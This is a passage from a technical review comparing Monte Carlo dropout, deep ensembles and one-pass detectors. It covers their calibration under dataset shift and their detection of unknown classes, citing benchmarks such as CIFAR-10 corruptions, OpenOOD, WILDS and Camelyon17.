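Dropout and the ensemble are equally accurate on the corrupted images, within the margin of error. The ensemble is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.206 ± 0.009 compared with 0.251 ± 0.009 for dropout, and these 95% intervals do not overlap. Relative to the single network, dropout reduces ECE by a little over 60% as much as the ensemble does, with one training run instead of four.

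Neither method makes the probabilities trustworthy at this level of corruption. If the networks are overconfident at every level of confidence, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. The single network would then have an average confidence of about 0.88, dropout 0.83 and the ensemble 0.78, although all three are right on fewer than 60% of the images. The single network's NLL is worse than the 2.303 it would get by giving all ten classes equal probability, even though it picks the right class more than half the time.

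Disagreement between dropout passes rose fourfold from clean to corrupted images, and disagreement between ensemble members rose almost fivefold. The nearly constant dropout bands that Djupskås and colleagues found in small regression networks are therefore not typical of image classifiers. Dropout still responds too weakly here, since its disagreement is half the ensemble's at the same accuracy.

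Some of the ensemble's lower confidence may come from its individual members. Their expected entropy, which is total entropy minus disagreement, is 0.417 nats, compared with 0.327 for a single network. About a third of the rise in entropy from the single network to the ensemble therefore comes from members being less confident than the single network. A member and a single network should behave alike if they train in the same way. Zamyatin and colleagues do not discuss the difference, and its cause is unclear.

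Zamyatin and colleagues also departed from the original dropout method by training the network without dropout and switching it on only for prediction, which they call common practice. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation depends on training with dropout, and a network trained without it has not adapted to missing units. Dropout might have scored better if Zamyatin and colleagues had trained with it or chosen the rate by search. They also left out temperature scaling, which, judging by the 2019 figures for severe corruption, would have been close behind dropout.

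The rerun mainly tested BatchEnsemble, which tries to obtain an ensemble with few extra parameters by sharing one set of weights and learning a small rescaling for each member. On the corrupted images, its members' disagreement was just 0.008 nats and its ECE was 0.308, close to the single network's. Dropout's passes disagreed more and its ECE was lower, even though it also uses one set of weights and learns no differences between passes. Methods that avoid training several full networks therefore have to be judged by how much their predictions differ, not by whether they are called ensembles.

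### Recalibrating an ensemble

An engineer can combine temperature scaling with an ensemble by rescaling each member before averaging or by rescaling the average afterwards. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared the two on eight tasks with real shifts instead of artificial corruptions. The shifts included new scanners in mammography, new staining procedures in tissue slides, new locations for wildlife cameras, and drawings in place of photographs. They trained 420 networks and formed ensembles from random groups of three, often with different architectures, but did not test MC dropout.

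Ensembles were better calibrated than their individual members under shift, whichever recalibration method they used. Applying temperature scaling to the members before averaging always gave a lower ECE on the shifted data than applying it to the average. On familiar data, scaling the average gave the lower ECE for five of the eight tasks.

A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence when members favour different classes but usually raises accuracy. An ensemble of perfectly calibrated members therefore tends to be underconfident.

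Suppose three calibrated members each have 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.80. Their ensemble might have 83% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.77. Temperature scaling after averaging would sharpen the ensemble's predictions until their average confidence was about 0.83, matching its accuracy on familiar data. On shifted data, accuracy might fall to 65%, and confidence to 0.70 without the scaling or 0.77 with it. Without scaling, the ensemble's underconfidence offsets part of the overconfidence that the shift causes.

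For the same reason, lower confidence is not always an improvement. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) tested ensembles in which each member used its own Bayesian approximation. Under realistic shifts, these ensembles were almost always less overconfident than a single approximation, but they were not necessarily better calibrated, because averaging can make a method underconfident if it was not overconfident to begin with.

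Roschewitz and colleagues also found a simple way to improve a single network's calibration under shift. To the held-out data used for temperature scaling, they added about one texture photograph, unrelated to any of the tasks, for every ten ordinary images, and labelled each one with equal probability for every class. The fitted temperature then had to account for inputs on which the network should be uncertain. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, but sometimes worsened it on familiar data. For ensembles, adding the texture images often made calibration worse.

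Training can also make a network less confident. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing, which replaces a target of 1 with a slightly lower value, with a loss term that rewards high entropy. Before any recalibration, this roughly halved the ECE under shift on two of the natural-image tasks. Both this method and the texture images need only one trained network, as MC dropout does, but they also need only one pass per prediction. No experiment here compares them with dropout directly, but dropout should have to outperform them to justify its extra passes.

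Starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, made a bigger difference. Networks fine-tuned from such models were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and a check on model size indicated that the gain came from the earlier training, not the extra parameters. Ensembles of fine-tuned networks, with temperature scaling applied to each member first, were the best calibrated. For many image tasks, the choice of starting weights may therefore matter more than the choice between dropout and an ensemble. Fine-tuning several networks also takes less compute than training several from scratch.

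### Whether capacity or accuracy explains the ensemble's lead

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single member and is usually more accurate, so its better calibration might come from those advantages rather than from averaging different solutions. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. Under medium to strong corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals. The team took this as a sign that capacity does not explain the ensemble's results.

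This control was incomplete because doubling the filters in successive layers multiplies the weights between them by only about four, not ten. More importantly, the wider network was no more accurate on the corrupted images, so the test could not show how a single network that matched the ensemble's performance would behave.

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four 18-layer residual networks with one wider residual network that had nearly the same Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same classes. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on one of the small networks. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. The ensemble and the wide network mostly helped on the same images and by similar amounts. They were about as similar to each other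 as two ensembles or two single networks with matched performance.

Abe and colleagues next tested whether ensembles perform better under shift than their performance on familiar data predicts. Across 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, accuracy on familiar data closely predicted accuracy on shifted data. Ensembles followed the single-network trend rather than exceeding it, for accuracy as well as for NLL and the Brier score. Ensembles that mixed architectures also followed the trend, as did MC dropout. By this standard, neither method gives extra protection against shift, and the ensemble does better on shifted data because it was already the better model on familiar data.

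The results of Zamyatin and colleagues are consistent with this. Their ensemble was better calibrated than dropout on corrupted images, and accuracy there can't explain the gap because the two were equally accurate. But the ensemble was already more accurate and better calibrated on clean images, so under the argument of Abe and colleagues we would expect it to be better calibrated on corrupted ones too.

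This test could not be applied to ECE, because Abe and colleagues found little correlation between a single network's ECE on familiar data and its ECE on shifted data, and so had no trend against which to compare the ensembles. This agrees with the warning from Ovadia and colleagues that good calibration on clean data does not usually carry over to shifted data. When Abe and colleagues replaced ECE with the root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, they found a linear trend on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the networks split into two groups with different trends. Ensembles again did no better than single networks that had similar calibration on familiar data. The evidence for this is therefore strongest for the Brier score and NLL, and less clear for ECE, which most comparisons of dropout and ensembles report.

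Abe and colleagues also challenge the use of disagreement as a separate warning sign. The variance between ensemble members was higher on shifted images. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the variance differed by at most a few percentage points, so it hardly helped to tell the two kinds of image apart. In a simple one-dimensional test, by contrast, a Gaussian process had much higher variance away from the data even at the same level of noise. They conclude that ensemble members should not count as true samples from a Bayesian posterior, and they advise caution in treating disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty.

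Roschewitz and colleagues later showed that ensembles are better calibrated than their own members. This does not refute the argument of Abe and colleagues, who accept that finding, because the later study did not compare ensembles with single networks of matched performance. Its check on foundation models suggests that size alone is not enough for a single network to replace an ensemble, and that the network would need better training or better starting weights.

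Abe and colleagues still describe ensembles as a dependable way to improve a network, and note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. But their result suggests that a team that can train only once has an alternative to relying on dropout: it could train a stronger single network, which might be as well calibrated under corruption as an ensemble of weaker ones. Adding dropout to that network would still lower its confidence, but on their evidence it would not make the network perform better under corruption than its performance on familiar data predicts. All their shifted datasets contained only known classes, however, so it remains unclear whether disagreement between predictions helps with inputs from unknown classes.

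## Detecting unknown classes and rejecting likely errors

If an input belongs to none of the classes a network was trained on, any prediction is wrong, so the system can avoid an error only by making no prediction. Detecting such inputs depends on how the uncertainty scores rank them against inputs from the training classes, so a method can improve calibration without improving detection.

### From a score to a decision

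An engineer picks a score, such as one minus the highest averaged probability, predictive entropy, or the disagreement between dropout passes or ensemble members. The engineer then computes that score on held-out inputs from the known classes and sets a threshold that most of them, often 95%, stay below. In use, the system rejects every input that scores above the threshold. To test the detector, researchers feed it inputs from classes absent from the training data and count how many it rejects.

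The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95) summarises such a test in one number, but authors define it in opposite ways. Zamyatin and colleagues define it as the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, treats OOD inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the system rejects when it rejects 95% of OOD ones. Lower is better under both definitions, but the two figures are not comparable.

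Rejecting unknown classes is a different task from rejecting wrong answers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. The classifier may correctly label an ape of a breed it has never seen, and it may mistake an ordinary bear for an ape. An OOD detection test counts accepting the bear as correct because bears are a known class, even though the classifier's answer is wrong.

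The difficulty of detection depends on the choice of unknown classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD, because they also show distinct objects, and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. Far-OOD images are usually easier to detect, and most of the literature has tested on them. Whether a dataset counts as near or far depends on the training data. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) count the NotMNIST letters as near-OOD for MNIST because the two datasets share a similar background. In the 2017 experiments, dropout sometimes gave near-certain predictions on the NotMNIST letters.

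### Photographs against house numbers

Zamyatin and colleagues also tested detection in their rerun of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They used SVHN images of house numbers as the unknown inputs and the highest averaged probability as the score. The table shows means over five seeds, with 95% intervals for the detection results.

| Measure | Single network | MC dropout | Ensemble of four |
|---|---|---|---|
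| AUROC | 0.893 ± 0.024 | 0.884 ± 0.009 | 0.924 ± 0.011 |
| FPR95 (house numbers accepted) | 0.318 ± 0.071 | 0.324 ± 0.019 | 0.199 ± 0.024 |
| Predictive entropy on CIFAR-10 (nats) | 0.073 | 0.120 | 0.136 |
| Predictive entropy on house numbers (nats) | 0.480 | 0.608 | 0.829 |
| Disagreement on house numbers (nats) | – | 0.122 | 0.277 |

Dropout did no better than the single network at detection. Its AUROC and FPR95 were slightly worse, with intervals that overlap almost entirely. In the same study, dropout clearly improved calibration on corrupted photographs, with intervals that did not overlap. The ensemble improved both calibration and detection, although the detection improvement is clearer in FPR95 than in AUROC, where its interval just touches the single network's.

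Dropout raised entropy on the house numbers, but also on the familiar photographs, so the two remained about as hard to separate. The ensemble's entropy was only slightly higher than dropout's on the photographs but much higher on the house numbers. High entropy on unknown inputs is not enough to detect them. In the 2019 benchmark, Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave the house numbers the highest entropy of all the methods, but it barely changes which images rank as most uncertain.

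More disagreement also did not guarantee better detection. Zamyatin and colleagues tried a variant of BatchEnsemble that rescales individual convolution kernels. Its members disagreed by 0.043 nats on the house numbers, about a third as much as the dropout passes, but its AUROC was 0.911.

The practical value of these figures depends on how rare unknown inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 images show unknown classes, a threshold that accepts 95% of the images from known classes rejects the other 495. It also rejects about 80 of the unknown images with the ensemble and 68 with dropout. With either method, more than 85% of the rejected images come from known classes.

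As in the calibration tests, dropout might have done better in networks trained with it, and the result concerns a single far-OOD dataset.

### Unknown newsgroups and unknown bacteria

Dropout did better in the text and genetics experiments of Ovadia and colleagues. They trained a small recurrent network to sort messages from ten groups in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, and it reached 95.5% accuracy. The unknown inputs came from the other ten newsgroups and from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a quite different collection of text. They ran dropout with a rate of 0.1 and five passes, and their ensemble had ten members.

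Most methods had the highest entropy on the unrelated text, less on the unknown newsgroups, and the least on the known ones. Dropout separated known from unknown text more clearly than the plain network did, but only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the unknown newsgroups, the harder case. Last-layer dropout did worse than the plain network, with more confident wrong answers, especially on the unrelated text. Running only the final layer many times takes little compute, but here it removed the benefit of dropout.

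The genetics experiment is closer to a real use, because a laboratory that sequences environmental samples can expect to find bacteria that were not in its classifier's training data. Ovadia and colleagues trained a convolutional network to assign DNA sequences to ten classes of bacteria, which it did with about 80% accuracy, and added sequences from 60 other classes to the test. They then measured accuracy on the mixture of known and unknown bacteria as they raised the confidence threshold. The ensemble did best by a wide margin, followed by dropout, then temperature scaling, with last-layer dropout and the plain network behind.

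Even for the ensemble, accuracy was below 65% among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9. Every unknown sequence counts as an error, so accuracy would be higher with fewer of them in the mixture, but users can't control that proportion and usually don't know it. Both experiments report curves and histograms without an AUROC, and a method can score better on the curves by being less confident overall. Their evidence that dropout helps is therefore weaker than the house-number test's evidence that it doesn't.

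### Total entropy or disagreement

Epistemic uncertainty should rise on an unknown class, which suggests that disagreement detects unknown classes better than total entropy does. Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested this in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using an ensemble of five 50-layer residual networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Their nine OOD datasets ranged from similar ImageNet classes to colonoscopy frames and random noise. The table gives averages over the nine datasets, in percent.

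| Score | AUROC, one network | AUROC, five networks | FPR95, one network | FPR95, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 84.5 | 86.7 | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Total entropy | 86.0 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| Expected entropy | – | 88.1 | – | 57.5 |
| Disagreement | – | 83.5 | – | 78.8 |
| Energy | 88.6 | 90.2 | 47.7 | 43.4 |

Disagreement performed worst of the ensemble's scores, and worse than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, disagreement had an FPR95 of 90%, compared with 59% for the single network's entropy.

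Disagreement is high only when members make confident but conflicting predictions, and on most of the unknown images the individual members' predictions had low confidence. Disagreement was also about the same on familiar and unknown images with the same expected entropy.

The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement was the best score. Its images were chosen because a trained network classifies them confidently and wrongly. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the individual members were more confident on these images, so their predictions could conflict. Disagreement may therefore still be useful as a second check on inputs that each network classifies confidently.

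Xia and Bouganis propose a different explanation for why ensembles detect unknown classes better than single networks. Each member is itself a detector that makes its own mistakes, and averaging the scores cancels some of them. On this account an ensemble doesn't need its members to disagree more about unknown inputs, and it should improve any good score. The energy results support this. The energy score is

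$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

where $z_k$ are the logits. Unlike the softmax, it depends on their overall size. Logits of (10, 0) and (20, 10) give the same probabilities, but energies of about −10 and −20, and the higher energy indicates the less familiar input. Switching one network from entropy to energy lowered the average FPR95 by 14 points, while adding four more networks and keeping entropy lowered it by 4. Averaging energy over the five networks gave the best result of all.

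Energy's advantage disappeared on the ImageNet classes most similar to the known ones. A single network had an AUROC of 76.0% with energy and 78.2% with entropy, and the ensemble had 79.7% with total entropy. The FPR95 was above 80% for every score, so none would filter such images well.

For dropout, Jaeger and colleagues compared the scores over 50 passes and found no general benefit from disagreement either. In one test, a convolutional network classified animals in wildlife-camera photographs that included species withheld from training. The error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.175 with total entropy, 0.175 with expected entropy and 0.218 with disagreement. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on house numbers, disagreement was marginally better than total entropy, at 0.535 against 0.540. Expected entropy generally beat disagreement on familiar data, as theory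 predicts, but disagreement had no corresponding advantage on shifted data. In the 2026 experiments on large image classifiers, the supposedly aleatoric part was also often better at detecting withheld classes.

A more recent proposal measures disagreement relative to the most that the average prediction allows. Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, take the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the winning class's probability over the dropout passes and compute

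$$u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1$$

for $K$ classes. The variance of a probability with mean $m$ cannot exceed $m(1-m)$, so $u$ grows rapidly as the passes approach complete contradiction. With 100 passes on an MNIST classifier, the median of $u$ was 0.33 on digits and 19.19 on pictures of clothing. Those medians correspond to a variance of about 3% and 66% of the maximum. When heavy noise reduced accuracy on digits from 99% to below 10%, however, the median rose only to 0.53. The score therefore responded strongly to unknown objects and hardly at all to corruption that made the classifier useless. Hoblos and colleagues report no AUROC and no comparison with ordinary dropout scores or an ensemble, so it is unclear how much the new formula contributes.

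### Detectors that need one pass

Energy belongs to a large family of detectors that use one trained network and one pass. Others measure distance in the network's features, the activations just before its final layer. The Mahalanobis detector stores the average features $\mu_k$ of each training class and computes

$$d(x) = \min_k\,(f(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_k)$$

where $f(x)$ are the features of the new input and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training features around their class averages. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to the closest stored training examples. Density methods model how probable the input itself is. Zhang and colleagues left detectors with generative models out of their benchmark, on the grounds that these were generally less competitive and had not yet worked at the scale of ImageNet.

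The benchmark covers about 40 methods. The AUROC figures below, in percent, come from an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. ASH, in the last row, removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing a score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
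| The same after temperature scaling | 88.1 | 91.0 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No detector is best on every dataset. ASH is the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour method is best on CIFAR-10 but does worse than the plain softmax on ImageNet's near-OOD images. Training also affects detection, and with a data augmentation method called AugMix, ASH reached 82.2% on ImageNet's near-OOD images, the highest figure in the benchmark.

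These results don't include MC dropout or deep ensembles, so the methods can be compared only loosely, across studies. With the same type of network, the plain softmax scored 90.7% on far-OOD images here and 89.3% on house numbers in the rerun by Zamyatin and colleagues. The nearest-neighbour detector's 93.0% is therefore in the same range as the 92.4% achieved with four networks. The detector needs no extra training run, but it has to store the features of the training data and search them for every input, which Zhang and colleagues found can be far slower than using the softmax score.

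*Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) compared the methods directly. Dropout improved only marginally on the softmax baseline, ensembles improved on it more, and Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC, whether it used one network or several. That ranking does not hold on ImageNet, where the Mahalanobis detector is close to chance on near-OOD images.

In the same comparison, a deep ensemble that distinguished an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays detected X-rays with fractures with an AUROC of 0.704. Another ensemble, which distinguished lung opacity from fluid around the lung, had an AUROC of 0.445 on X-rays with fractures or pneumonia. This is worse than chance, so the ensemble tended to assign lower uncertainty to the unknown findings than to the known ones. This may be because pneumonia often appears as an opacity in the lung, which was one of the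 known findings.

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of detectors on medical images, also shows how much the data can change the ranking. One detector combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of one network. On ImageNet's near-OOD images, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 49.7% for it, no better than guessing. On far-OOD images in OpenMIBOOD's surgical video test, it scored 93.8% on the area under the precision–recall curve, another ranking measure where higher is better. On the same test, the version that uses only one layer scored 14.5% and the nearest-neighbour detector scored 13.4%. An engineer therefore can't use a general leaderboard to choose a one-pass detector, and the same is true of choosing a dropout rate.

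### Errors and unknown classes together

A detector of unknown classes may also flag images of known classes whose appearance has changed. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the in-distribution set of their ImageNet test. The AUROC of the plain softmax on near-OOD images fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors lost more than 10 points. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a fault, because a person would still recognise a dog in a blurred image.

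But the network was right on only 54% of that enlarged set of familiar images. If it misclassifies the blurred dog, a user wants the picture rejected. Jaeger and colleagues therefore argue that a detector should reject a classifier's wrong answers, whatever their cause, and that the score used to evaluate the detector should also reflect how many errors the classifier makes. They recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, one ranks the inputs from most to least confident, calculates the error rate among the accepted inputs at each possible threshold, and averages these rates. A lower AURC is better.

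An example with four inputs shows how AURC differs from AUROC. One classifier makes a single error, on its third most confident answer. Its error rates when it accepts its one, two, three and four most confident answers are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average of these rates is its AURC, 0.146. Another classifier gets its two least confident answers wrong, so its error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2 and its AURC is 0.208. The second classifier has a perfect AUROC of 1 and the first only 0.67, but the first has the better AURC because it makes fewer errors. The difference between the metrics matters for dropout because dropout changes the classifier's answers as well as its confidence.

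Jaeger and colleagues compared plain softmax confidence with confidence averaged over 50 dropout passes on six datasets. They used small convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT) that was pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for some of the tests.

| Test | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, dropout | ViT, softmax | ViT, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
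| CIFAR-10, familiar | 5.62 | 5.23 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 9.77 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers | 533 | 546 | 456 | 490 |
| Tissue slides, familiar | 10.1 | 6.93 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Tissue slides, shifted | 143 | 151 | 62.5 | 304 |
| Wildlife cameras, familiar | 62.3 | 52.6 | 86.1 | 113 |
| Wildlife cameras, shifted | 69.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 145 |
| Wildlife cameras, withheld species | 217 | 180 | 267 | 163 |

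The tests with unknown classes left out images from known classes that the classifier got wrong, so their results measure how well confidence separates unknown inputs from correctly classified ones.

Dropout does not reliably beat the plain softmax by this standard. With the convolutional networks, it was better on all six familiar test sets and most of the shifted ones, usually by a small amount. Jaeger and colleagues found that training with dropout had made these networks more accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so some of the gain came from fewer errors rather than better detection of them. With the transformer, dropout still helped slightly on five of the six familiar sets but did much worse under several shifts. On tissue slides, it was slightly better than plain softmax on familiar data, but its AURC was almost five times as high under shift, so validating only on familiar slides would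 have missed the problem.

The study's main finding is that no method from the literature beats a simple softmax baseline across realistic shifts. It counts averaged dropout confidence among the softmax baselines, so the finding is about more elaborate detectors. For instance, Mahalanobis distance on the transformer was among the best at detecting unrelated images, but it did worse than softmax confidence on familiar wildlife photographs, with an AURC of 188 compared with 86.1.

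Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the plain softmax look worse than it is. In 32-bit arithmetic, logit margins of 20 and 30 both give a probability of exactly 1, so the two inputs can no longer be ranked. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 94.9% to 85.9%. They used 64-bit numbers to avoid the problem. In a 32-bit comparison, part of the apparent advantage of dropout or an ensemble could come from rounding, because an average over several predictions is less likely to be exactly 1.

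The study did not include deep ensembles. The best evidence on how they handle errors and unknown classes together still comes from the newsgroup and bacteria experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, whose accuracy curves include both kinds of mistake. The ensemble performed best in both experiments. Dropout also beat the plain network on the bacteria data, so its failure with the transformer is not universal.

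## Shifts met in medicine, remote sensing and engineering

Researchers can control the size of a shift by blurring or rotating photographs, but a network in use is more likely to be given data from a new camera, a different hospital or a later year. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in such ways. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* compared MC dropout, deep ensembles and many other methods on six of them. Ensembles outperformed dropout on the image tasks by a wider margin than in most of the corruption experiments, but on the text tasks they were hardly better than a single network.

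### Wildlife cameras, satellite images and cells

Three of the six tasks involve classifying images. In the wildlife task, the model identifies which of 182 animal species appears in a photograph from an automatic camera, and the test photographs come from new camera locations. In the satellite task, it distinguishes 62 types of building and land use, and the test images come from different years. In the cell task, it identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, and the test images come from different experimental batches.

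All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, with a new, random final layer. Monte Carlo dropout averaged ten forward passes, and each ensemble had five members. Because the members shared the pretrained weights, they started much closer together than in the original deep ensemble method.

The study reports a signed version of ECE, which keeps the direction of the gap in each bin:

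$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr)$$

The signed calibration error is ECE without the absolute value, so it equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, however the predictions are binned. A negative value means overconfidence. For example, a network with 70% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.85 has a signed error of −0.15. Overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another, so the study also reports ordinary ECE, which was usually almost the same in magnitude.

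The identity also lets a reader work out average confidence from the published figures. On the shifted test data, they come to:

| Task | Single network: accuracy | Single network: confidence | MC dropout: accuracy | MC dropout: confidence | Ensemble: accuracy | Ensemble: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 0.708 | 0.848 | 0.710 | 0.848 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Satellite images | 0.518 | 0.871 | 0.515 | 0.864 | 0.569 | 0.697 |
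| Cells | 0.083 | 0.345 | 0.083 | 0.371 | 0.122 | 0.183 |

Dropout barely changed accuracy or confidence. The ensemble was more accurate on all three tasks and much less confident. On the wildlife photographs it almost closed the gap between confidence and accuracy, with an ECE of 0.019 compared with 0.138 for dropout. On the satellite images the ensemble was still overconfident by 13 points, and dropout by 35.

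In the region of the world where the satellite models did worst, dropout classified 31% of images correctly and had a negative log-likelihood (NLL, where lower is better) of 5.40. That is worse than the 4.13 that would result from giving all 62 classes equal probability, while the ensemble did better, at 3.45. The order was the same on the cell task, with NLLs of 7.50 for dropout, 7.04 for equal probabilities and 5.68 for the ensemble.

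The study trained six networks and formed each ensemble by leaving out a different one. Any two ensembles therefore share four of their five members, which makes the published error bars too narrow. The differences in ECE are too large for this to affect the ranking. The ensemble's figures for familiar wildlife cameras are also nearly identical to those for new ones, which looks like an error. The single network's accuracy fell from 81% on familiar cameras to 71% on new ones, but the ensemble's drop is unclear.

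Dropout did much better when the same team tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. At the mildest corruption level, its ECE was 0.011, compared with 0.014 for the ensemble and 0.080 for a single network. At the strongest level, the ECE was 0.141 for dropout, 0.075 for the ensemble and 0.217 for the single network. Ovadia and colleagues had found a similar pattern.

The CIFAR-10 networks used dropout differently from the others. The team trained them from scratch with dropout after every convolutional and linear layer, and averaged 50 passes for each prediction. For the satellite and cell tasks, according to the tables, methods such as dropout covered only the classification head when the team combined them with an ensemble. If the same is true of dropout on its own, then on those tasks the team tested last-layer dropout, which had already performed poorly in the 2019 benchmark. On the wildlife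 and cell tasks, the team also chose a dropout rate of 0.1 over 0.2 because it gave slightly better classification, not because it gave better uncertainty estimates. The results are therefore strong evidence against adding a little dropout to a pretrained image network, but weaker evidence against using dropout throughout a network trained with it.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples were available for the network tested on the corrupted images, so they served as a reference for how close each method comes to the Bayesian answer. At the strongest corruption level, dropout's predictions were closer to the reference than the ensemble's, with a total variation distance of 0.277 compared with 0.310. But the ensemble was better calibrated and classified 73% of the images correctly, compared with 63% for dropout and 59% for the reference. Other researchers have questioned whether the samples represent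 the true posterior. If they do, being closer to it did not improve accuracy or calibration under this shift.

### Reviews and comments

The two text tasks used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. In one, the network predicts the star rating of an Amazon review, and the test reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews. In the other, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, with separate results for comments that mention particular demographic groups.

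Dropout was better calibrated on the reviews, with an ECE of 0.020, compared with 0.058 for an ensemble of five and 0.067 for a single network. All three were right on about 66% of reviews. Dropout applied only to the last layer had an ECE of 0.069, so the benefit came from random masks in earlier layers.

On the comments, the result depended on which demographic group a comment mentioned. Averaged over all groups, dropout and an ensemble of four were tied, with ECEs of 0.007 and 0.010. That average did not show the harm dropout did on the group with the lowest accuracy, where dropout was right on 33% of comments with an ECE of 0.417, and the ensemble was right on 42% with an ECE of 0.349. Reducing the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.01 recovered most of the lost accuracy but never made dropout better than the single network.

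The ensemble performed almost exactly like a single network on both text tasks. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* suggests that the members started so close together that they ended at the same solution. But the image networks also shared a pretrained starting point, and their ensembles worked well. Shorter training is unlikely to explain the difference, since the comment models received 84,000 updates and the wildlife models 97,000. The text models used a learning rate three to ten times smaller, which may have kept the members closer to where they began, though the study did not test this. DistilBERT was the only language model in the study, so the failure could be specific to it.

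### Pathology slides from other scanners

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes from five Dutch medical centres, and the task is to recognise breast cancer that has spread to the nodes. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 34-layer residual networks on about 383,000 image tiles from three centres that used the same make of scanner. The shifted test set had about 256,000 tiles from the other two centres, which used scanners from Philips and Hamamatsu.

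They compared ten dropout passes with ensembles of five and repeated each experiment ten times. Their measure was the area under the accuracy–rejection curve (AUARC), which is like AURC but averages accuracy instead of the error rate, so higher is better. With mutual information as the uncertainty score, the results were:

| Method | Familiar scanner | Other scanners |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.904 ± 0.129 | 0.951 ± 0.039 |
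| Deep ensemble | 0.974 ± 0.002 | 0.958 ± 0.004 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.974 ± 0.003 | 0.969 ± 0.003 |

Under shift, the ensemble's average lead over dropout was less than a percentage point, but the two methods differed more in consistency. The dropout runs averaged 0.904 with a spread of 0.129. Since no run can score above 1, this spread suggests that one or two runs went badly wrong. A hospital that trains a single dropout network could get a similarly bad one, whereas an ensemble of five reduces the effect of one bad network.

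Changing the uncertainty score mattered about as much as changing the method. With two classes, one alternative to mutual information sums the predictions' distances from their median. Using it raised dropout's average under shift from 0.951 to 0.959 and the ensemble's from 0.958 to 0.962, narrowing the gap between them from 0.007 to 0.003. Wang and colleagues designed the study to compare such scores rather than the methods that produce the predictions.

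BatchEnsemble did better than the full ensemble on the other scanners, although its members hardly disagreed in the CIFAR-10 rerun by Zamyatin and colleagues. BatchEnsemble may have done better because its networks made fewer errors, since AUARC depends on accuracy as well as uncertainty.

Changing the averages used in batch normalisation may matter more for these slides than either method. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using averages stored during training. Slides from another scanner have different averages, so the stored ones no longer fit. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* instead used averages from each batch of test images, which removed the loss of accuracy on its version of Camelyon17 and improved calibration. This needs no extra training, but the system has to process images in batches.

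### Brain scans from other hospitals

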